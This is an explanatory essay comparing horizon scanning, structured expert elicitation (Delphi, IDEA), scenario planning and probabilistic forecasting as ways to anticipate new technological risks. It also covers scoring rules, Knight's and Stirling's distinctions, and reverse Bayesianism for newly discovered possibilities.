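# Horizon Scanning and Probabilistic Forecasting as Ways to Anticipate New Technological Risks

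## How horizon scanning and probabilistic forecasting work

A horizon scan is a structured search, usually by a group of experts, for early signs of issues that few people have noticed yet. The group collects candidate issues, debates them and ranks them by importance, usually without estimating how probable each one is. In probabilistic forecasting, people state a numerical probability that a defined event will happen by a certain date. Once the date has passed, someone compares the probability with the outcome. Conservation scientists have run a global horizon scan every year since 2010. American intelligence agencies funded much of the best-known research on forecasting.

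Cloud laboratories show the difference. These companies run biological experiments, largely by robot, for customers who send instructions over the internet. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) lists them among 20 emerging issues. According to the entry, cloud labs make advanced biology available to people without their own laboratory, but the lab may never learn why a customer wants an experiment done. The entry also describes a lack of biosecurity guidance for this arrangement and lists the issue as most relevant within five years.

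A forecaster would want a much narrower question, such as "Before 1 January 2030, will the government of a G7 country state publicly that a customer used a commercial cloud laboratory to make a toxin or pathogen intended to harm people?" This question is resolvable, meaning that by the stated date everyone can agree on the answer. If one person answers 2% and another answers 15%, both forecasts can be scored in 2030. But the question omits most of the scan entry, including accidents, misuse that no government announces, and the missing guidance that originally worried the experts. The entry covers all of these but is far harder to mark right or wrong.

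### The 2020 bioengineering scan

*Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, by Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, distinguishes exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further signs that a known issue is really emerging. Software can search far more text than people can, but most automated searches depend on keywords, and choosing keywords requires some idea of what to look for. Many scans therefore still rely on people reading, going to conferences and asking colleagues.

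The bioengineering scan was manual and exploratory. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival, led the scan. Kemp and colleagues describe the procedure in enough detail to follow from start to finish.

A panel of six experts recruited the participants. They wanted a balance between areas such as plant science, medicine, industry and biosecurity, and wanted about half the group to be new, since some of the organisers had run a similar scan in 2017. The final group had 38 people from six continents, 19 of them newcomers. Twenty-three worked in the natural sciences and 15 in the humanities and social sciences. The organisers concede that industry, policy-makers and affected communities were under-represented and that most participants came from developed economies.

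Each participant then submitted between two and five issues, which had to be specific as well as "novel, plausible and high-impact". A particular upcoming change in the rules on genetically modified organisms would qualify, but gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, such as making a virus spread more easily) was too broad. The report on the 2017 scan, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, explains that a broad heading like "regulation of bioengineering" tends to outscore any one of the narrower issues it contains. After merging duplicates, the organisers had a long list of 83 issues.

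Participants then had about three weeks to complete the first round of scoring. Working alone and anonymously, each gave every issue a score from 0 to 1,000 for its "suitability", which combined plausibility, novelty and impact. No participant could use the same score twice. They also said whether they had heard of each issue before. In response to comments on the score-sheets, the organisers merged eight more issues into four.

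People use a scale of 0 to 1,000 very differently, so the organisers converted the raw scores into z-scores. For a participant whose scores have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, a raw score *x* becomes

z = (x − m) / s.

Suppose a generous participant's scores have a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100, while a harsh participant's have a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 50. If the first gives cloud labs 800 and the second gives them 350, each score is one standard deviation above that participant's average, so both become a z-score of +1. The organisers averaged the z-scores for each issue and kept the top 41, roughly half of the list.

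They had considered scoring plausibility, novelty and impact separately, and asking participants to state how uncertain they were. They rejected both ideas, partly to keep the results comparable with 2017 and spare participants the extra work, and partly because they thought experts were poor judges of their own uncertainty. As a result, the average score does not show whether an issue reached the list because the group thought it likely, or because the group thought it unlikely but expected its impact to be enormous.

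Participants received the shortlist of 41 issues on 13 September 2019. For each issue, at least two people acted as "cynics" and researched its background, so that someone other than the proposer would know the subject. On 9 October, 25 of the 38 participants met in Cambridge. They discussed each issue for about ten minutes, and the proposer had to stay silent until at least three others had spoken. After each discussion, everyone scored the issue again anonymously. The 20 issues with the highest average z-scores at the end of the day became the final list. Participants chose the number 20 by consensus, partly because there was a clear gap between the scores of the upper and lower halves of the shortlist.

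The second ranking differed considerably from the first. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop. Kemp and colleagues interpret this as a sign that deliberation changed people's minds. It probably did, but 13 of the original scorers were missing from the second round, and their absence would have moved some issues up or down on its own. The size of the change also doesn't show whether the new list is better than the old one, and the scan offers no outside standard for checking either.

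The organisers did not rank the published list because they did not want to give a false sense of precision. They grouped the issues only by when they would matter most: five within five years, nine in five to ten years, and six after that. Cloud labs are in the first group, agricultural gene drives (genetic changes built to spread through a wild pest population) in the second, and the malicious use of advanced neurochemistry in the third.

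In the 2020 scan, unlike the 2017 one, the organisers secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates at the nomination stage by proposing more speculative, transformative issues. They asked two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the nine issues that the first pair proposed reached the shortlist, and four of those reached the final 20, a much better rate than other participants achieved. With only two people involved, it is hard to tell whether the role or the individuals explain the result. Still, it suggests that experts hold back some of their stranger ideas unless somebody asks for them.

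### Delphi and IDEA

The practice of scoring in private, hearing what others think and then scoring again comes from the Delphi technique, which the mathematicians Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. In an early application, they asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

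Dalkey (*The Delphi Method*, 1969) lists three defining features of the Delphi method. Participants answer questionnaires anonymously. The exercise runs over several rounds, and a facilitator controls what participants learn about one another's answers. The group's opinion is a statistic, such as the median of the final round, so nobody has to negotiate a joint statement. Helmer-Hirschberg (*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, 1967) describes a version with four questionnaires, in which anyone whose answer falls outside the middle half of the responses has to defend it or reconsider.

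The Delphi method was designed to keep participants from talking to each other. Dalkey thought that the person who talks most in a face-to-face meeting sways the result, whether or not that person knows most. He also thought that much of the conversation has little to do with the problem and that members feel pressure to conform. In 1968 he tested the method against face-to-face discussion with university students, in 14 groups of 11 to 30 people who gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-style questions. More often than not, discussion made the group's estimate less accurate and anonymous feedback made it more accurate. These questions had known answers, so he could check the estimates, but the results may not apply to experts judging a technology that does not exist yet.

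Opinions in Delphi groups also tend to converge as the rounds go on, and Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reports that the convergence was pronounced in most cases. This may happen because people learn from each other, or because those with outlying views tire of defending them, since the rules require only them to explain their answers. The tendency to converge is awkward when a search is meant to find what most experts have overlooked.

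The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), which the 2020 scan followed, is a later variant that does not press experts to agree. It arose from requests by the Australian government for better biosecurity decisions. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, sets out the steps. A varied group of experts first investigates the questions, and each member gives a private estimate. The facilitator shows them how their answers compare. They then discuss the differences openly, in a room or online, clarifying words they had interpreted differently and testing each other's evidence. Each expert makes a second private estimate, and an analyst combines these mathematically.

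IDEA brings back group discussion, despite the evidence against it from Dalkey's experiments. To limit the harm, participants make private judgements before and after the discussion, and they do not have to agree at the end. An expert with an unusual view can argue for it directly and be questioned about it, instead of writing a justification for the facilitator to pass on, as in a Delphi exercise.

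In the standard form of IDEA, experts estimate facts as numbers. For a quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and finally their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies within the range. The extremes come first so that experts think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a best guess. If an expert claims 70% confidence on ten such questions, about seven of the ranges should contain the true value. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA for rare disease trialists* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same four steps to doctors planning trials with very few patients, for questions such as how many of 20 patients on standard treatment would typically have a given outcome.

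Numerical forecasts can be checked against later measurements. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight random groups 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many days the water would be warmer than 28°C and how many turtles would be stranded. Monitoring programmes later provided the true figures. A group's pooled estimate was almost always more accurate than its individual members' estimates, and second-round estimates improved on those from the first.

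The bioengineering scan borrowed the sequence of steps but changed what people were estimating. A suitability score of 800 out of 1,000 is an opinion about what deserves attention, and it cannot later be checked against a measured value. This approach is also CSER's general policy. In its guide to the method, CSER accepts that a scan can include probabilities, but says that it tends to limit numerical judgements to when an issue might emerge and how much priority further research on it should have. CSER classes scanning as foresight, which explores a range of possible futures, and contrasts this with forecasting, which makes predictions. Scans and forecasts share much of the same method for questioning experts, so that method does not explain why the two look so different.

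### Scenario planning

Scenario planning is a third tradition that often appears alongside these two and is easily confused with scanning. It means building several detailed, plausible futures and testing plans against them, without saying how likely each one is. SRI's *Scenario planning* notes that people widely credit Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at RAND, with originating the method. According to strategy+business, Kahn began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons.

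The oil company Shell made the method famous in business. In 1967 two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an exercise on the year 2000 that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. According to *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on the company's scenario archives, the exercise produced essentially two worlds. One was a harmonious world of free trade, which Shell's version renamed the "Belle Epoque". The other was a "world of internal contradictions", full of protectionism and government control, in which oil ran short for political reasons. Wack later claimed that Shell's 1972 scenarios had let it foresee the 1973–74 jump in oil prices. The history treats this claim as part of the considerable hyperbole around the method. Scenarios don't come with probabilities, so it is hard to judge how much credit planners deserve when one resembles what happened.

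The common workshop version today is the two-by-two matrix, for which *Scenarios* (2024), from the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science), provides a worksheet. The group picks two important and uncertain drivers of change, draws them as crossing axes, and writes a story for each of the four corners. For cloud labs, one axis might run from strict to careless checks on customers and the other from a handful of large firms to hundreds of small ones. A policy that works only if there are a few large firms fails in two of the four corners, and the planners learn this without having to decide which of the four futures will happen. In GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the group can scan first and build its scenarios from what it finds.

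### Forecasting questions and their scores

Forecasters begin with the wording of the question, which they usually check with the clairvoyance test. A question passes if an observer who knew everything that will ever happen could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will cloud labs become a biosecurity threat by 2030?" fails because even an observer who knew every experiment that every cloud lab ever ran would have to ask what counts as a threat. The question about a public statement by a G7 government comes much closer to passing, though a careful question-writer would also specify which officials can speak for a government and whether an accusation against an unnamed company counts.

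To remove the ambiguity, the question-writer has replaced what people care about (misuse of cloud labs) with an observable proxy (an announcement). If misuse happens and the government keeps it secret, the question resolves "no" and the forecasters who gave low probabilities appear accurate.

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns each probability into a grade. The most common one is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. Write *p* for the forecast probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the squared error,

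Brier = (p − o)²,

so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose the event happened. A forecaster who had said 10% scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81, and one who had said 60% scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Somebody who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Some tournaments, including the American ones described below, add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.

Expressed as a penalty, the logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the same event, the penalty is −ln(0.1) = 2.30 for the 10% forecast and −ln(0.6) = 0.51 for the 60% forecast. If the event had not happened, the 60% forecast would have received the larger penalty under both rules.

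| Forecast | Brier, event happened | Brier, event did not happen | Logarithmic, event happened | Logarithmic, event did not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |

Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof is short. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

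q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2(p − q), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*, and that point is the minimum. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between forecast and outcome lacks this property. Someone who believed in a 10% chance would expect a penalty of 0.18 for forecasting 10% but only 0.10 for forecasting 0%, so forecasters would learn to round small risks down to zero.

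The Brier score and the logarithmic score, both proper scoring rules, treat rare events differently. If one forecaster gave 1% to an event that then happened and another gave 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.61 and 6.91. A forecast of exactly zero would have received an infinite logarithmic penalty. The logarithmic score is therefore better for distinguishing a one-in-a-hundred danger from a one-in-a-thousand danger, while the Brier score penalizes a single bad miss less severely. Under either rule, it takes many questions to start to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones, because an event with a true chance of 10% still happens one time in ten.

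From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored the largest early test of this kind, a series of forecasting tournaments. Research teams recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probabilities of several hundred geopolitical events, such as a leader leaving office or a country defaulting by a given date, and to update their estimates as news came in. The developers of IDEA took part, and Hemming and colleagues credit the tournaments with showing the value of varied groups, comparing estimates, and settling what a question means through discussion.

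The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere. By Tetlock's account, its best forecasts beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, after which IARPA dropped the competing teams. The main finding was that some people forecast consistently better than others and that accuracy can be improved. Each year the project named the top 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters". Most of them were not specialists in the questions they answered. As a group, they did not slip back towards the average the following year, as they should have if their success had been luck. About an hour of training in probability and common biases made ordinary volunteers more accurate, and so did working in teams.

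The organisers' method of combining forecasts also helped. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes pooling judgements from a diverse group as best practice. The Good Judgment Project also gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the average further towards 0% or 100%. The organisers reasoned that each forecaster is cautious because they hold only part of the evidence, so the average is closer to 50% than the combined evidence would justify. Most of the questions closed within a year, so the organisers could quickly learn who forecast well.

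## What makes a technological risk unprecedented

People call a technological risk "unprecedented" for at least four different reasons. The event may never have happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Experts may disagree about how probable it is. The outcome may be too vague or too contested to define. Or nobody may have thought of the risk. A single technology can raise all four problems, but a method that deals with one may not help with the others.

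### Four kinds of novelty

On 2 December 1942, the physicist Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, the process that makes both reactors and atomic bombs possible. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013), a study of how beliefs should change when people discover new possibilities, uses this as an example. Nobody could have calculated the chance of success from earlier attempts, but Fermi and Leo Szilárd already knew that uranium multiplies neutrons, which showed that a chain reaction was possible. Forecasters can still learn a good deal from theory and laboratory measurements about how likely an event is when it has never happened before.

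Experts can disagree even about technologies with a long record. *Keep it complex* (Stirling, 2010) summarises 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of producing energy. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies. The studies estimated costs rather than probabilities, but they show that experts can each appear confident while disagreeing widely with one another.

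Much of the argument over genetically modified crops is about what would count as harm. Stirling (2012) points out in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that some people worry about human health, and others about rural livelihoods, local food cultures or corporate control of seeds. They could agree on the probability of every outcome and still disagree about whether the crops had done harm.

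An outcome can also be hard to define because people have only a rough idea of it. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson (2021) discuss solar geoengineering, which could involve spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. They think doing this on a large scale is bound to have side effects that nobody can yet describe.

Nobody can give a current example of a danger that no one has thought of, because giving the example requires thinking of the danger. Steele and Stefánsson therefore use a simplified story from the past. A conservationist is deciding whether to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. She considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. It does not occur to her that it might eat native plants instead and become a pest itself. The real release, in Australia in the 1920s, went well and eradicated the cactus,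 but some other attempts at biological pest control there did not go well.

Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility, and it is always relative to a particular person or group. Steele and Stefánsson count people as aware of a possibility only if they could take it into account in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This definition counts both someone who has forgotten a danger and someone who lacks the science to imagine it as unaware. A colleague can remind a regulator who has forgotten a danger, but the first industrialists had no colleague who could have told them that their factories would warm the planet.

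Some of the best-known surprises were closer to the forgetful regulator's case. Stirling mentions the damage that apparently harmless chemicals did to the ozone layer, and the new ways in which brain diseases such as BSE ("mad cow disease") spread through animal breeding and the food chain. Official assessors did not at first treat either as a possible risk, although dissenters had warned of both early on.

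### Knight's distinction and Stirling's grid

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished measurable "risk" from unmeasurable "uncertainty". People face risk when they know, from calculation or statistics, how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases. They face uncertainty when they cannot form such a group, usually because the situation is too unusual.

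One of Knight's examples of risk is a champagne maker whose bottles sometimes burst. The maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but a nearly constant share do, so the losses become a fixed cost like wages. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces uncertainty instead. There are too few comparable decisions to calculate a useful frequency, so the manufacturer has to rely on judgement.

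Knight's uncertainty mainly concerns events that have no usable past frequency. The manufacturer in his example knows what might go wrong, namely that the new capacity may not pay for itself. Knight briefly mentions events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that they hardly count as errors of judgement, but only as one item in a list of factors.

Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, accounts for such surprises by asking how confident people are about the probabilities and how confident they are about which outcomes are possible. The answers produce a grid with four cells.

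| | Confident about the outcomes | Not confident about the outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Confident about the probabilities | Risk, as with familiar diseases or airline safety statistics | Ambiguity, as with disputes over what harm from modified crops would mean |
| Not confident about the probabilities | Uncertainty, as with the effects of changing interest rates | Ignorance, as with the ozone layer before anyone suspected the chemicals |

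In this grid, an event with no past frequency belongs under risk if well-tested theory gives its probability, and under uncertainty if experts have little basis for estimating it. Stirling also stresses that the cells describe how people regard their knowledge, not how good it really is, so two experts may put the same technology in different cells.

The ambiguity cell covers both outcomes that people can't yet describe, such as the side effects of geoengineering, and disagreements about whether an outcome is a harm, such as corporate control of seeds. More research may help people describe the side effects, but it may not help at all with the disagreements, which Stirling notes can continue even after the outcome has occurred.

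### Why an unlisted possibility has no probability

To assign probabilities, a person lists possibilities, only one of which can come true, and divides 100% among them. A possibility missing from the list has no probability of its own, which is different from having a very low one. A person can bet on a danger they give a one-in-a-million chance, insure against it and raise the figure when new evidence arrives, but they can do none of this for a danger they have never thought of.

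Suppose a laboratory invents a technique for altering soil bacteria. Its safety team assigns probabilities to the worst outcome of the coming year: 70% to no incident, 20% to an infected worker and 10% to bacteria escaping from the building. If the team then learns that the bacteria cannot infect people, it can use Bayesian updating (the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence) to remove that outcome and divide its 20% among the others in proportion to their probabilities. The chance of no incident rises to 70/80, or 87.5%, and the chance of an escape rises to 10/80, or 12.5%, so no incident is still seven times as likely as an escape.

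Ordinary updating can shorten the list in this way but can't lengthen it. Adding a possibility in advance with a probability of zero would not help either, because Bayes' rule multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so the result would still be zero.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Now suppose instead that the team still has its original three possibilities, and a visitor points out that the bacteria could pass their altered genes to other microbes in the laboratory's waste. Under the rule that Karni and Vierø call "reverse Bayesianism", the team gives the new possibility some probability, *d*, and scales down each old probability *p* to

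(1 − d) × p.

If the team decides that the new possibility deserves 10%, every old figure shrinks by a tenth.

| Worst outcome of the year | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No incident | 70% | 63% |
| A worker is infected | 20% | 18% |
| Bacteria escape from the building | 10% | 9% |
| Altered genes pass to other microbes | Not on the list | 10% |

Karni and Vierø's rule for adding a newly discovered possibility runs Bayesian updating backwards. It makes room for the new possibility by reducing the probabilities of the old ones in proportion. If an infection was twice as likely as an escape before the discovery, it is still twice as likely afterwards. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about how people choose. The main one is that discovering a new possibility should not change which of two options a person prefers if the options differ only in what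 they would bring about under the old possibilities.

Their theory also covers the discovery of new actions, which is how they classify the 1942 chain reaction. People already knew about explosions and electricity, and they discovered a new way to produce them. In such cases, old possibilities split into groups of more detailed ones, and the probability ratios between the old possibilities still hold between the groups that replace them. This suggests that a search for technological dangers should cover new ways of causing familiar harms as well as new kinds of harm.

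Reverse Bayesianism does not determine *d*, however. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine people's starting probabilities either. That is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it is of little use to the safety team. The team probably most wants to know whether the newly discovered danger has a 0.1% or a 30% chance, and it will have to find that out some other way.

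Steele and Stefánsson object that the old ratios should sometimes change. In one of their examples, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when your partner claimed to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests something you had not thought of, that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship, because the party would explain what you saw. Similarly, if someone pointed out to the safety team that the bacteria might form spores that survive disinfectant, the team would have good reason to think an escape more likely relative to an infected worker.

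A defender of reverse Bayesianism could answer that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party, so you are not comparing the same possibilities as before. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, and it does seem a lot to accept just to save the rule. They accept that the rule may hold in the narrower settings its supporters have in mind, such as when the new possibility is incompatible with all the old ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since loosened the theory so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities. Keeping the old ratios is a sensible default for people who have checked that the new possibility has no bearing on them.

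### Reserving probability for "something else"

The safety team could have prepared for the visitor's suggestion by including a "catch-all", an entry for everything it had not thought of. Suppose it had started with 63% for no incident, 18% for an infected worker, 9% for an escape and 10% for "something else". On hearing about gene transfer, it could have moved, say, 4% from "something else" to a new entry, leaving 6%. It would not have needed to change the other figures or use a special rule for discoveries. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends this approach, arguing that it lets orthodox Bayesianism handle new possibilities well.

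Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all can do everything its supporters want. If it means literally every other way the world might be, people would have to understand the complete set of possibilities to know what their own list leaves out. That seems hard to do when they can't put some of those possibilities into words. A catch-all also fails to describe the reasoning of someone who has no idea that their list is incomplete. An outside observer could add one for them and give it a probability of zero, but this would describe what the observer knows rather than how the person reasons.

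They do accept a more modest catch-all that stands for whatever people suspect they may have left out. It can change a decision. Suppose a government expects geoengineering to bring a net benefit of 10 units, on average, if one of the outcomes it has listed occurs, and a net loss of 200 units if something else happens. With a 10% chance of something else, the expected value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11,

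so the government should refuse, even if geoengineering looks better than doing nothing under every outcome on its list. With a 2% chance, the expected value is 5.8 and the government should go ahead. The decision changes when the catch-all reaches just under 5%, and the government also had to guess how bad the unknown outcome would be.

Steele and Stefánsson suggest that experience can guide such guesses, since someone who has often overlooked important possibilities in new or complicated situations should expect to do so again. Karni and Vierø (2016) extended their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. Neither idea gives a precise figure, and in experiments people tend to reserve too little probability for causes missing from a list. Even with a well-chosen figure, the safety team would know only that it had probably missed something, not that it should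 check the waste tank.

### Can one-off events have probabilities?

These difficulties concern possibilities that are missing from the list. Bayesians can reasonably insist that an event on the list can have a probability even if it has never happened and can happen only once. For them, a probability measures how strongly someone believes something given the evidence, so it does not require a long series of similar cases.

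Knight concedes that business people estimate their chances of success in unique situations and act on those estimates. He also accepts that nothing is absolutely unique, so people can always find some comparable cases if they define similarity loosely enough. When only a single case is at stake, he thinks it generally makes no practical difference whether its probability is measurable.

People can also estimate the chance of a new event by breaking it into more familiar steps. Suppose the safety team thinks there is a 10% chance that someone mishandles a sample this year, a 5% chance that a mishandled sample leaves the building, and a 2% chance that escaped bacteria survive outdoors. The chance of all three is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.01%. The team can make this estimate without having seen such an accident, but the estimate covers only the route the team has described.

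The best forecasters in the intelligence tournaments succeeded on questions about one-off events, such as a particular leader leaving office on a particular date. This suggests that probability estimates for such events can be more than guesswork. The evidence is weaker for rare technological disasters, because most of the questions concerned familiar kinds of political event.

Stirling does not deny that people can assign such probabilities, but he objects that when the evidence is thin, calculation cannot produce one objectively correct figure, and a precise number can hide how much the experts disagree. This is a good reason to publish the range of estimates, but not to avoid numbers. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and would certainly prevent an accident costing $100 million. It is worth buying, on average, if the chance of the accident is above 5%. If the experts' estimates range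 from 8% to 20%, they can all recommend the precaution despite disagreeing. If the estimates range from 1% to 20%, the disagreement could change the decision, so it is worth finding out why the experts disagree.

### Choosing a method

For an event with no past frequency, forecasters can use theory and loosely similar cases, and break the event into steps. When experts disagree about a probability, a structured elicitation such as the IDEA protocol can show whether they have different evidence or understood the question differently. If the outcome is hard to define, people have to decide what they mean before anyone can forecast it. They may write several questions, such as one about farmers' incomes and another about wild plants, or build scenarios while the possibilities are still too vague for questions. None of this requires searching for new dangers, because the people involved already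 know roughly what they are worried about.

Van Veen and Ortt (2026), in *Anticipatory Methods for the Emergence of Radically New Technologies*, also argue that the choice of method should depend on the kind of uncertainty. Drawing on case studies that include fusion energy and quantum technologies in healthcare, they conclude that forecasting is suitable only under certain conditions, mainly when the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. They think methods for exploring several plausible futures apply much more widely. However, these broader methods are not always the right ones for a problem. If experts disagree about whether the chance of a known accident is 1% or 20%, listing more kinds of accident will not settle their disagreement.

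The group strictly needs to search for new items only to find dangers it has not thought of. It can ask outsiders and dissenters, who may already know of such dangers, or press its own members for stranger ideas, as the organisers of the 2020 bioengineering scan did by using devil's advocates. Once somebody has described a danger, the group can work out what it would involve, argue about how likely it is and often write a forecasting question about it.

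## The case that forecasting questions leave out unprecedented risks

Before anyone can forecast a danger, somebody has to write a question about it. Some critics of forecasting think that this step filters out the dangers that matter most, and that horizon scans catch some of what it loses. Their argument can be set out in premises:

1. To score a forecast, people need a question whose wording they all accept and a date by which everyone will know the answer.
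2. New dangers are at first too vague for anyone to supply either.
3. People who write questions choose from the subjects they already know to ask about.
4. So forecasters get too few questions about unprecedented dangers.

Vagueness and the habits of question-writers are separate reasons for the conclusion, so it could still be true even if one turned out to be unimportant.

### Fixed wording, a date and the 10% to 90% range

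Forecasting questions clearly need agreed wording and a closing date. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that someone who says an outcome "might happen" could mean a 10% chance or a 90% chance. If the outcome does not happen, they can say that it almost did, or that it still will. Agreed wording makes the first excuse harder to use, and a closing date rules out the second.

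The date can be far off, however. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks*, collected 6,707 questions from three public forecasting platforms to test how well AI models could forecast. Some of the questions concern events decades away. Organisers can score a question about whether an accident will happen before 2060, but they will have to wait a long time.

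IARPA, which sponsored the intelligence tournaments, was much more selective. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, is a reply to Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme events, and his co-authors, who had called superforecasting research a "masquerade". It explains that IARPA wanted quick feedback and questions of medium difficulty, so it used events that its expert question-writers thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. Virtually nobody could get better at predicting whether the S&P 500 share index would rise or fall the next day, so that question was too hard. Asking whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war the next day was too easy, because virtually everyone would get it right.

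The arithmetic of the Brier score shows why a tournament would leave out rare events. If the true probability is *q* and a forecaster reports *p*, the error adds

(p − q)²

to their expected score. A forecaster who says 50% when the truth is 40% loses 0.01 on average. One who says 0% when the truth is 1% loses 0.0001, a hundred times less. An organiser who wants to find the best forecasters therefore learns little from a question about a rare event, even though a government might care far more about the difference between 0% and 1% for nuclear war than between 40% and 50% for a change of prime minister.

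This filter removes improbable events, which are not always the same as unprecedented ones. Nobody had announced the birth of a child with an edited genome before 2018, but an expert in 2017 could reasonably have put the chance of such an announcement within a few years above 10%.

The filter relies on the question-writers' own estimates. Suppose they give a new danger a 2% chance, mainly because nothing like it has happened before. They drop the question, so no forecaster gets to answer 15%. This seems to systematically disadvantage new dangers, though the filter's purpose is to measure skill quickly. Someone who wanted to monitor dangers could keep the scoring without the filter.

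### Rigour and relevance

A question-writer can nearly always find an observable proxy for a vague new danger, as with the G7 question about cloud laboratories, so the claim that new dangers are too vague for forecasting questions is too strong. But the proxy may have little to do with the original worry.

Tetlock (2015) described a trade-off between rigour and relevance in forecasting questions in *Edge Master Class 2015*, a seminar with scientists and technologists. A rigorous question resolves clearly within a set time, while a relevant one bears on something policy-makers care about, such as the stability of the eurozone or Vladimir Putin's intentions. He said that these big questions cannot go into a tournament as they are, and that rigorous questions tend to be about small things. For instance, the yield on Spanish government bonds is only slight evidence of whether the eurozone will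 survive.

Tetlock's remedy was to ask a cluster of small questions about each big one. To judge whether China was becoming more aggressive, forecasters might estimate its future defence spending and the chances of several kinds of naval clash. Margaret Levi, another participant, objected that each event could have its own local cause, so several of them together would not necessarily mean that China would act more aggressively on a larger scale. Tetlock agreed, and claimed only that the answers would tip the debate one way or the other.

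*Two directions for research on forecasting and decision making* notes that decision-makers can't always tell whether a rigorous forecasting question has any connection to their decision.

The trade-off is probably worse for new technologies than for international politics. Analysts of the South China Sea can use decades of incidents to guess which small events matter. Nobody has a comparable history of attacks that began in cloud labs, so question writers have much less basis for choosing what to watch.

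Tetlock also mentioned a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT that keeps some of the vagueness. Forecasters predict what a panel of experts will later conclude, for example whether Russia has become more aggressive over the past year. The panel's verdict settles the question, so nobody has to define "more aggressive." A similar question could ask whether most members of a named biosecurity panel will say in January 2030 that cloud labs have made biological attacks easier. This covers much more of the original scan entry than the question about a government statement does. However, it rewards forecasters for predicting the panel's opinion, so if the panel overlooks a danger, forecasters who also overlook it will score well.

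Question-writers could even use a panel for harms that nobody can describe yet. They might ask whether, within ten years of a large geoengineering programme starting, a panel will report a serious side effect that was missing from the official assessment. Forecasts would give a probability for this "something else" category, but they would not identify the side effect.

### Who chooses the questions

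The intelligence community wrote the questions for the IARPA tournaments at first. From the third year, according to Tetlock, the Good Judgment Project took over with a team of political scientists. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, which members of the project co-wrote, says the questions came from scenarios that intelligence analysts "routinely confront". The first question in the list published by Moore, Swift and colleagues opened on 1 September 2011 and asked whether the six-party talks with North Korea would formally resume that year.

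The tournament questions clearly came from what their writers already knew to ask about. But the sponsor wanted to improve the everyday work of intelligence analysts, which is mostly about familiar subjects. Because the question-writers were asked for familiar subjects, the tournaments are a poor guide to what they would produce if asked to look for new dangers.

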